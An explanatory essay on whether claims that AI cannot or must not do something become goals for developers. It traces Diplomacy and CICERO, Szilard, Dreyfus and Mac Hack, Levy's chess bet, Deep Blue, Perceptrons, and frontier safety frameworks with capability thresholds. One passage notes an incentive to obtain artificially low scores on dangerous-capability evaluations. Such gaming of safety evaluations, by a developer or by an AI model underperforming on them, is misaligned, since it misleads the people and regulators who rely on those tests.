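# How declared impossibilities and red lines become targets for AI developers

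## What it would mean for a statement to become a target

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), philosophers, scientists and quite often AI researchers themselves have publicly claimed that machines would never manage certain tasks, or not for a very long time. More recently, governments, AI companies and campaigners have begun to say what AI systems must not do. Machines have now done many of the tasks in the earlier claims, which raises the suspicion that calling a feat impossible or forbidden may give developers something to aim at. This is hard to test, because a statement can come before an achievement without having helped to bring it about.

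Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s, is a small example. Seven players each run a European power around the time of the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once, so everybody depends on allies who may be lying. In November 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a program that plays the game against people and negotiates with them in ordinary language. According to Meta's *CICERO* (2022), Diplomacy was regarded as "a nearly impossible challenge in AI". In a technical post, Meta (2022) reported that CICERO scored more than double the human average on an online Diplomacy site and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

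Noam Brown, one of the program's makers, explains the choice of game in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. In 2019 his team had finished with poker and wanted a new game. People suggested Hanabi, Werewolf and Settlers of Catan. Brown thought five people could crack Catan in a year, so the team asked "what would be the hardest game to make an AI for" and chose Diplomacy.

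That looks like a reputation for impossibility turning into a *target*, meaning a capability that developers adopt as a goal, as shown by their stated motives, spending, prizes or choice of what to measure. But Brown also says that AI research on Diplomacy goes back to the 1980s, and that the AI company DeepMind and the University of Montreal were working on a version without conversation at about the same time as Meta. So the reputation may have caused the work, given existing work a specific goal, or come before the work without influencing it. The second explanation fits best here, because the research already existed and the difficulty of the full game determined which version Meta's team chose.

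### Cannot, not yet, must not

A *declared impossibility* is a public statement that AI cannot do something, where "cannot" may mean never, not for a long time, or not at present. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, quotes a report for AI100, an organisation that studies the future of AI, which found "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The quotation combines two claims. The first, that no such robots are on the horizon, is a forecast that later events can refute. The second, that they are probably not even possible, is about what any machine could ever do, and Russell complains that the report offers no argument for it.

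Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, made a long-range forecast when he compared worry about superhuman AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. He treated it as possible but too far off to matter. Brown's forecast was about his own project. According to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, he expected in 2019 that success would take a decade, but it took three years.

Remarks about present systems are more modest, because they are not predictions about future ones. The sociologist Harry Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, noted that nobody yet knew how to make a machine reliably translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. French gives the two objects different genders, so the translator has to know which was too small. Before the article appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis told Collins that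 programs could now handle around 90% of such puzzles.

A bet adds a stake, a deadline and a condition that both sides can judge. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It requires no prediction, but while scores stay low it publicly shows what machines cannot yet do.

A *red line* is a statement that an AI system must never, rather than cannot, have a certain capability, behave in a certain way or serve a certain use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site written in support of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, distinguishes red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces restricts a use and binds the people who run a system, even though the system may well be capable of the surveillance. A rule that a system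 must refuse every request for help with biological weapons restricts behaviour and binds the system's designers.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer or regulator has said should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt if an AI system reaches it.

Developers set out these thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy that lists them and explains what follows when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, covered twelve such policies in December 2025. At their core is an if-then rule. The developer picks an ability that would pose a severe risk, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. It then runs *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something harmful, and if the results come too close to the threshold, it must add safeguards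 before going ahead. The trigger is usually an ability because the computing power used to build a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is what matters but nobody can yet estimate it reliably, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed them if stricter safeguards were in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports.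 Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such frameworks.

### How a statement could steer research

One way a statement can become a target is by irritating someone. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in England that people who looked to the atom for industrial power were talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Germany that spring, read this in a newspaper and began to wonder how Rutherford might be wrong. While crossing a London street, he realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a reaction in which each split atom set off others. Herbert Anderson, who worked on the first nuclear reactor, attributes the episode partly to temperament in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), writing that experts who say that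 something cannot be done "can irritate a man like Szilard".

A statement can also be useful without annoying anyone, provided it is exact enough to work on. A programmer can work on the trophy sentence but not on "Machines cannot think." Collins observes that it is easy to make a computer cope with any specific failure once someone has pointed it out, and that even a description of the failure helps programs that learn from the internet, because they can learn from the description. He also thinks such repairs are shallow, because one example stands for an indefinite number of others. He separates critics who hope to change researchers' minds from critics who play to outsiders. A critic who wants to be heard inside the field has to describe the fault in terms its members can use, and is probably more likely to end up setting their agenda for that reason.

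Money and prestige can also turn a statement into a target. Brown told No Priors that after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, people asked what machines still could not do. The main answer was reasoning about hidden information, and poker, where players hide their cards, became a very popular research problem. Anyone who says what machines still cannot do also shows researchers where they can make a name for themselves. Grants and prizes also attract people who do not care about the original claim.

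Competition can also push developers toward a target. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and within weeks teams in Paris and New York were trying to find out whether it released the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs. According to Anderson, the French kept publishing a week or so before his own group at Columbia University. People in a race don't need to believe the original statement, or even to have heard it, as long as they think a competitor is going ahead. This may be the most worrying route for red lines, because a government that reads a list of abilities too dangerous to allow may well suspect that its adversary wants them.

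### Prophecies and measures

Social scientists have long studied how a prediction can change the thing predicted. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. A *self-fulfilling prophecy* is a belief that starts out false and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", now better known as a self-defeating prophecy, which fails because of how people respond to it.

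A claim that something is impossible may defeat itself by provoking someone like Szilard to try it. It can also fulfil itself if it persuades funders to stop paying for the work, and then perhaps nobody ever learns that it was false. Warnings of danger can be self-fulfilling too. Merton describes two nations that think war is inevitable, respond to each other's moves by stockpiling arms, and so help to bring the war about.

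Goodhart's law is about measures rather than predictions. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For example, during Brown's years in poker, research teams played their programs against one another in an annual contest. The last round of Texas hold'em has about 2.5 billion possible hands, too many to plan for individually, so the programs grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way. The contest became a competition to use more groups, and the number rose from 5,000 in Brown's first year to 30,000 and then 90,000. His program won in 2014 but then lost to human professionals by a sizeable margin over 80,000 hands. The professionals stopped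 to think about difficult hands, while the program acted instantly. Brown later worked out that letting the program search for a better move during a hand was worth as much as making it about 100,000 times larger, while three years of scaling had made it about 100 times larger.

Capability thresholds create the opposite pressure. A developer avoids expensive safeguards if its model scores low on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it is tempted to get a low score. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry about limits on estimated risk, which may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

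### Explanations that need no influence

Even when a success closely follows a denial, both may simply come from interest in the same capability. People rarely bother to declare something impossible if nobody wants it. If a capability is valuable, researchers will pursue it and sceptics will argue about it. Superhuman AI is an obvious example, and the AI100 report did not introduce it as a goal. Russell describes it as part of the field's long-term goal, and finds it odd that anyone should defend the field by saying that it will never get there.

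General progress may also produce a capability without anyone aiming for it. Three years after CICERO, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had off-the-shelf language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no special training. They did have to build a *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test, and they refined the written description of the board until a fairly small model could reliably complete a match. Completing a match is much easier than beating people at it, so CICERO was still ahead of its time. But machines would probably have been playing passable Diplomacy by 2025 even if Meta's team had chosen a different game.

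Selective memory also distorts the record. Writers repeat confident denials that failed more often than ones that held, because the failures make better stories. Anyone who collects only the famous blunders will conclude that success nearly always follows denial, whatever the real rate. Those who succeed also have a reason to play up how hopeless the task looked. The description of Diplomacy as nearly impossible comes from Meta, which had just succeeded at the game, and its announcement does not name anyone who had held that view. The bias can also run in the other direction. Merton remarks that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite events as proof of having been right from the start. A denial that ended a promising line of research would look like sound judgement years later.

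### Four checks

Four questions help to tell these explanations apart:

1. Did the work begin before the statement or after it?
2. What did the developers say moved them?
3. Did money or staff shift after the statement?
4. What would probably have happened without it?

Developers' own accounts are more trustworthy when they date from before the success. The last question can only be answered with an educated guess, though the guess is much better if several groups were working independently.

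Szilard's case shows that the answers can conflict. He had not worked in nuclear physics before Rutherford's speech, so his work did begin after it. He named the speech as his starting point, but only decades later, and he had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs the year before the speech. He did not get the roughly £2,000 he wanted to have someone test the elements one by one, and he could find no physicist who was enthusiastic about the idea. His first candidate, beryllium, did not work. He still needed the fission of uranium, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered without him.

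Rutherford's remark probably led Szilard to start thinking about a chain reaction five years early. It came before the discovery that made one possible, but did not cause it. Because of those five years, Szilard knew at once, in January 1939, what fission might mean. However, Enrico Fermi, who led Anderson's group at Columbia, and the French saw the importance of spare neutrons for themselves. They would very likely have been counting neutrons that spring even if Rutherford had never made the remark.

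## Chess: Dreyfus, Levy's bet and Deep Blue

AI has its own version of the story about Rutherford and Szilard. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote something close to a claim that computers could not play chess, and he later lost to a chess program written at MIT. His remark probably had little to do with why the program existed, although people usually say that the programmers set out to prove him wrong and beat him within two years.

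Chess was an old ambition by then. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1946 gave a chess-playing computer as an example of a machine that might think. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer for chess in 1950. He liked the game because its rules and goal are exact and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He also saw that, because people generally believed chess required thinking, a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by the word. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it.

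So the prediction of success came first, and Dreyfus was answering it.

### What Dreyfus wrote

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's forecast with the thin record of chess programs since then. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had produced a program that beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. A program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, and pointed out that the championship Simon had forecast was only two years away.

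In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT's AI laboratory, and lost. The newsletter of the AI researchers' professional group printed the moves together with his sentence about amateur chess. Seymour Papert, an MIT researcher who would soon publish his own claim about the limits of machines in *Perceptrons*, described what followed in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made the statement had he known that a strong program was about to appear. He also noticed a pun in "no program can", which may mean that no such program exists or that none could exist.

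Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess was correct. It begins with "Still" and refers to a deadline two years away, so it describes the programs of 1965, but Papert's quotation omits both details. Dreyfus went much further in the rest of the paper. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. Chess belonged to one of the others, where significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", more like brains. He wrote that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". The remark about amateur chess was part of his evidence for this much stronger claim, so Papert had some reason to treat it as more than a description of existing programs.

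Papert posed a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Mac Hack was significant progress, then Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers had failed its first test. If it wasn't, because the program was no world champion and did not think like a person, then the supposed limit was above the level at which most people play, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. This objection seems fair, since Dreyfus had not said what would count as significant.

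Later accounts made Dreyfus's claim simpler and stronger. Decades later, Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers would "never be any good for chess". CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a historical article on the program, describes him as believing that a computer could not beat even a child. Dreyfus had actually reported that one program had lost to one child. He did keep making the general argument, and in 1972 he published it as the book *What Computers Can't Do*. In the introduction, he complained that the tenth anniversary of Simon's forecast had passed without anybody in the field taking stock of it.

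### How Mac Hack began

Greenblatt grew up playing chess against university students in Missouri. He came to MIT in 1962 and, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), did not play for about three years. Then he went to California for a computer conference and visited the AI laboratory at Stanford. John McCarthy, who worked there, had brought a chess program from MIT, written largely by a student called Alan Kotok, and it was playing a match against a Soviet program. Greenblatt found printouts of the program's analysis in an office, went through the positions and was "just horrified by the play". He thought he could do better, and within a few weeks of getting home he had his own program running.

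In this account Dreyfus appears only afterwards, as a local critic whom somebody brought over for a friendly game. Papert writes that he had "the pleasure of arranging" the game, while Greenblatt credits Gerald Sussman, another member of their group. Perhaps Papert proposed it and Sussman brought Dreyfus, but either way the program already existed.

Sources disagree about when Greenblatt started. He puts his California trip in 1965, which would mean that he started before Dreyfus's paper appeared that December. But CASTAC, drawing on interviews with him in 2020, dates his start to mid-November 1966. The later date is more likely, because Mac Hack played its first tournament on 21 January 1967 and Greenblatt remembers the tournament as about a month and a half after the trip. In that case he began nearly a year after the paper appeared, at the university where Dreyfus taught, and may well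 have heard of it.

Greenblatt's stated motive is better evidence because it is specific and explains what he did next. As a strong player, he says, he was disgusted by the weak play he saw in the printouts, and his program corrected that fault. He was speaking nearly forty years later, so his memory may have simplified events. But if he had written the program to refute a famous critic, he would have had every reason to say so, because that makes a better story. Funding did not shift either. Mac Hack ran on a machine the laboratory already had, with support from existing Defense Department research grants, and Greenblatt calls it a sideline to his work on system software.

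Greenblatt says that the game with Dreyfus got a good deal of publicity and that stronger players then began to visit the laboratory, among them three national masters who were students at MIT. One of the three, Larry Kaufman, compiled the program's library of opening moves. If Greenblatt has the order right, Dreyfus's defeat helped to recruit people who improved the program, though this is a much smaller influence than the popular story gives him. The episode also took up some of Papert's time, which he complained in his memo of having to borrow from the real problems of robotics.

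Beating Dreyfus proved little about how well Mac Hack played, since he called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). Its tournament results are better evidence. Mac Hack lost four games and drew one in January 1967, but by late April it had achieved a performance rating of about 1820, which Greenblatt reckoned was close to the rating of the median tournament player. Dreyfus's claim about amateur chess had therefore stopped being true about sixteen months after he published it.

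### Counting out and zeroing in

Dreyfus's argument about how people play chess was better than his forecast. He based it on a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opponent's rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then works through moves and replies to find a way to exploit this, which he called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. That is far too few to find the rook by checking every possibility, so Dreyfus concluded that players must be drawn to the right place by cues from all over the board that they are only dimly aware of. He thought a digital computer could only count out.

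The computation needed for counting out grows very fast as a program looks further ahead. Chess programmers call a single move by one player a *ply*. If each position allows *b* legal moves, looking *n* plies ahead produces *bⁿ* sequences of moves. Papert took 30 as a plausible value of *b* for chess and 7 for checkers, where captures are compulsory and pieces block one another. With those values, looking six plies ahead produces 30⁶ (729 million) sequences in chess and 7⁶ (about 118,000) in checkers.

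Dreyfus knew that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut, so he needed to explain why computers could play checkers well but not chess. He claimed that a checkers program could explore all the possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert showed by arithmetic that this was impossible. Even with only five moves per position, twenty plies produce about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. The number of sequences grows exponentially in both games, but from a smaller base in checkers. On Papert's figures, looking four plies ahead in chess involves about as many sequences as looking seven ahead in checkers (810,000 against 824,000). This is a large practical difference, but it gives no reason to think that computers can play one game and not the other.

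A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game must stop at some point and estimate who is winning. A simple estimate adds up White's pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts Black's total. The program then works backwards from these estimates using a rule called *minimax*, which assumes that White will always choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. When it gets back to the current position, it plays the move with the best score for its own side.

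Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose White has examined one move fully and found that it leaves White at least a pawn ahead whatever Black does. White turns to a second move and sees at once that Black can answer it by winning a knight. White can skip Black's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta search*, always gives the same answer as the full minimax calculation. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, the number of sequences falls to roughly its square root, so a six-ply search examines about 54,000 sequences instead of 729 million. According to Greenblatt, with some 36 legal moves in a position, each further ply multiplied the work by about six.

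That was still too much for the computers of the 1960s, so programs also left out moves that looked bad. A *plausible-move generator* chose which moves to keep, and Greenblatt's kept many more than the one in Kotok's program, which he had seen at Stanford. Kotok's program considered the four most promising moves at each of the first two plies, then three, then two, and finally only one. It looked eight plies deep but followed just 576 sequences. Greenblatt thought this was hopeless, because a quick judgement of which move is best is often wrong, and a program that considers only one move cannot discover the mistake. In tournaments Mac Hack considered 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, plus captures. Without the captures, that makes about 128,000 sequences, roughly one in 190 of those in a full five-ply search. Mac Hack also continued its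 search to the end of an exchange, because a program that stops at "queen takes queen" counts a queen as won even when a pawn is about to take back.

Dreyfus wrote that every known rule for leaving moves out of the search either excluded some moves that might be good or left the exponential growth in place. Papert did not deny this, but he replied that people overlook good moves too, and that Dreyfus was measuring computers against a human player who never makes a mistake. He also suggested that the plausible-move generator did for the program roughly what zeroing in does for a person, though he warned against taking the comparison too literally.

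In the end programmers dealt with the exponential growth mostly by using more computing power. Shannon had described two kinds of program in 1950, one that searched everything to a fixed depth and one that picked out promising lines as a master does, and he much preferred the second. But after CHESS 4.0, a program from Northwestern University, won the American computer championships in the early 1970s with minimax and alpha-beta, programmers almost completely abandoned selective play, according to Ensmenger. Faster machines made the simpler method better year after year, without anyone having to understand chess more deeply. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, says each further level of search takes about four times the computing time, so a machine a thousand times faster can look about five levels deeper. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion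 Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus's account of how people play chess held up rather well. Ensmenger reports that later research found that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely mainly on perception and pattern recognition. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a person considers fewer than 100 in a whole move, so its success is not evidence that people unconsciously search through the possible moves in the same way. The mistake was to infer that a computer without human intuition could never do the same job. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had also believed that chess required thinking, said of Deep Blue that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as one can fly without flapping wings.

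### Levy's bet

David Levy's challenge was much easier to judge. In August 1968 Levy, then chess champion of Scotland, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet* that Levy, astonished to hear this from such a weak player, offered to bet £500 (then $1,250) that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, the British AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. Greenblatt remembers Papert joining the bet too.

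As with Simon and Dreyfus, the optimist's prediction came before the skeptic's denial. But Levy, unlike Dreyfus, named a sum, a date and an opponent. He was also careful to claim only what he had good reason to believe, that no program would beat one particular strong player by 1978, and he made no claims about intuition or the nature of computers.

Levy turned out to be right. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he explains that until 1977 he saw no point in a formal match, because no program was good enough. Then CHESS 4.5 began to do well. In 1978 he beat its successor, CHESS 4.7, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. The program ran on a Control Data mainframe.

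It is hard to find anyone who took up computer chess because of the bet. McCarthy had been involved with chess programs for years before he made it. The program Levy faced in 1978 belonged to a series from Northwestern, where students had entered CHESS 3.0 in the first tournament for computers, held in New York in 1970. Newborn, who organised that event, says it grew out of an offer by another researcher, Tony Marsland, to demonstrate his own program at a conference. He calls the annual tournaments "terrific catalysts for progress". As an organiser he had reason to praise them, but they did give programmers a reason to come back each year with something better, and a chance to discuss the day's games over coffee. A £500 bet was a much weaker incentive, and would not have paid for much time on a mainframe.

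Newborn does remember, though, that grandmasters laughed at the programs in 1970, and that some said good players used intuition, which nobody could program. Fifty years later he was still pleased to report that the laughing had ended. The mockery may have kept a few programmers working who would otherwise have stopped, but it was general and came from many people, so it can't be linked to a particular program.

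After 1978 Levy offered $1,000 of his own to the first program that could beat him, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. The prize went unclaimed for about a decade. In December 1989 Levy lost all four games he played in London against Deep Thought, a machine that students at Carnegie Mellon University had built. The machine was in Pittsburgh and sent its moves by telephone.

Deep Thought had not needed the incentive of Levy's money to get that far. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reports that in May 1988 it tied for second place in a field of more than 20 masters, and in August it beat Igor Ivanov, who was generally considered as strong as an average grandmaster. Levy was an international master, the rank below grandmaster, so he was no longer the hardest opponent available by the time they met. His bet and the *Omni* prize gave computer chess a goal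 that outsiders could understand, and programmers felt taunted by the challenge for twenty years, but they were already working toward a more distant goal.

### The Fredkin Prize and IBM

The more distant goal was the world championship, which Simon had named in 1957. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. This was twenty times what Levy and *Omni* offered, and there were smaller prizes for intermediate goals, one of which went to Deep Thought. Ensmenger argues that Fredkin's prize made researchers concentrate even more narrowly on machines that could defeat people.

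The Fredkin Prize probably sharpened the contest, but it is less clear that it brought in new people. Carnegie Mellon, which administered the prize, produced both Deep Thought and its rival Hitech, but Hans Berliner, who led the work on Hitech, was already writing a chess program there as a doctoral student in 1970, ten years before the prize. The prize was also small compared with the cost of the work. By 1997, when Deep Blue's builders collected the $100,000, IBM had spent millions of dollars on the machine.

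IBM's decision to take up computer chess is the clearest case in this history of a target drawing both money and people. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* says the company wanted the recognition that would come from beating the world champion. The timing suggests that IBM also acted because the championship now seemed within reach. As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, and IBM did not take up the challenge then. It did so in 1989, after Hitech and Deep Thought had each beaten a respected grandmaster. The company hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell from the Deep Thought team, and they became two of the main builders of Deep Blue, which had 480 chips designed specially for chess.

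In 1989, the near success of a few students gave IBM a much better reason to invest than a flat denial that a computer could be champion. Still, the doubters had helped to make the prize worth winning, because a company gets little recognition for a feat that everybody expects of a machine. *Newsweek* could put the 1997 match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand" because two centuries of admiration for chess and decades of argument about intuition had persuaded the public that something important was at stake. Dreyfus and the grandmasters added to that belief but did not create it, since Shannon had already counted on it in 1950.

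Without Dreyfus, Mac Hack would very probably have appeared at about the same time, since Greenblatt would still have seen the printouts at Stanford. Without Levy's bet there would have been fewer newspaper stories, and perhaps no match in Toronto, but the annual tournaments and faster hardware would still have produced stronger programs. Removing the championship as a goal would have changed more. Programs would still have improved as computers did, but it is hard to see why a company would have designed hundreds of chess chips and hired a team to beat one man.

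McCarthy, who had accepted Levy's bet in 1968, came to regret what this goal had done to the research. AI researchers called chess the drosophila of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity, because they expected to learn about intelligence in general from a small, convenient case. Simon and Newell had wanted chess programs to simulate human thought, but tournaments rewarded deep search, which taught researchers little about how people think. Brown's years in the poker contests followed a similar pattern. In 1997, after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he said, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

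## Perceptrons and the Lighthill report: declared limits that discouraged research

A year after Papert mocked Dreyfus for announcing what computers could not do, he and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about what simple *neural networks* could not do. These networks consist of many interconnected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learn from examples. No one embarrassed Minsky and Papert as Greenblatt had embarrassed Dreyfus. Research on neural networks was already shrinking, and for more than a decade most AI researchers took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill told the main funder of British university science that a central part of AI was failing. His report came out the next year, and British AI was then out of favour for most of a decade. These two cases are hard to explain if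 declared impossibilities generally attract effort.

### What a perceptron computes

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron to the press in 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Reporters saw a simulation that learned whether a square lay on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that the simulation could not have told squares from triangles in random positions, because it compared pictures by how much they overlapped, not by their shape.

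Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 sensors in a square grid called the retina. They sent signals to 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors, and these sent signals to eight output units. Each output unit multiplied every incoming signal by a number called a *weight*, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a *threshold*. Training adjusted these weights whenever the machine gave a wrong answer. The connections from the sensors to the association units never changed, so the machine was *single-layer*, meaning it had one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights solves a problem, training will find a solution after a finite number of corrections.

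For some problems, however, no such weights exist. The smallest example is *exclusive-or*, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose an output unit receives two inputs directly, with weights *w₁* and *w₂* and threshold *θ*. To compute XOR it must meet four conditions:

- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so *w₁* > *θ*.
- Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so *w₂* > *θ*.
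- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so *w₁* + *w₂* ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w₁* + *w₂* > *θ*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all four.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output removes the contradiction. This *hidden unit* has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 on each input and a weight of −2 on the hidden unit. When only one input is 1, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. When both are 1, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, as it does when both are 0.

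One of the Mark 1 perceptron's association units could make XOR computable if it happened to receive both inputs, so the popular claim that perceptrons could not compute XOR is too simple. Minsky and Papert had to prove a harder result.

### The theorems and the guess

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert limited how many points of the retina each association unit could take input from. Without a limit, a single unit could take in the whole picture and give the answer alone, which would reveal nothing about combining local evidence. They then asked how large the limit had to be for particular tasks. One task was parity, which is deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, and which extends XOR to the whole retina. They proved that parity requires at least one unit to take input from every point. Another task was connectedness, which is deciding whether the active points form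 a single object. The number of points a unit needs for this task grows with the retina and reaches many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. An ordinary computer can do both tasks with a short program.

Their simplest proof about connectedness has the same structure as the XOR argument. Each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the retina, and the figure is too long for any one circle to include both ends. Changing either end alone turns a disconnected figure into a connected one, but changing both leaves it disconnected. Units near the left end contribute *a* before the change and *a′* after it, units near the right end contribute *b* or *b′*, and all the others contribute *c*. To classify all four figures correctly, *a′* + *b* + *c* and *a* + *b′* + *c* must exceed the threshold, while *a* + *b* + *c* and *a′* + *b′* + *c* must not. This is impossible because the first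 two totals add up to the same number as the last two.

Minsky and Papert offered little more than an opinion about networks with several adjustable layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They acknowledged that someone might still discover a powerful learning theorem.

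Readers treated the guess as if the theorems had proved it. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the AI community widely took the results about single-layer machines as showing that neural networks of every kind were a dead end. Minsky and Papert both later acknowledged something like this, though their tone reflected the standing of neural networks at the time. In 1981, when neural networks were out of fashion, Minsky said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when they were back in fashion, Papert complained that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do.

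Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected to the broad reading in a 1970 review. He wrote that nobody who worked on perceptrons thought the single-layer machine was typical, and that people are bad at parity too, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. His point about single-layer machines seems right, but the one about people is weaker because it defends the perceptron as a model of human vision without making it a more useful machine.

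### Who left, who stayed and who paid

The two other main American groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had given up neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared. Both knew that hidden layers would make their machines more powerful, but training them was difficult. When a network with a hidden layer gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in either layer, and nobody had a reliable rule for deciding which weights to change. J. K. Hawkins had described this obstacle in a 1961 review, with XOR as an example, and Rosenblatt included it in a list of open problems the next year.

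Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he turned to antennas that learn to ignore jamming, where his training rule for single-layer networks worked well. Engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. At SRI, funding for neural networks ran out in 1966. The group there hired one of Minsky's students and started building Shakey, a mobile robot, using *symbolic AI*, in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols.

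The timing does not rule out Minsky's influence, because he had been attacking perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen of SRI remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". But Widrow and Nils Nilsson, Rosen's colleague, both stressed the training problem when they explained why they left. Publications from before 1966 describe the same problem, so their explanation does not look like hindsight. Minsky's criticism probably made it easier to leave a line of work that was already stuck.

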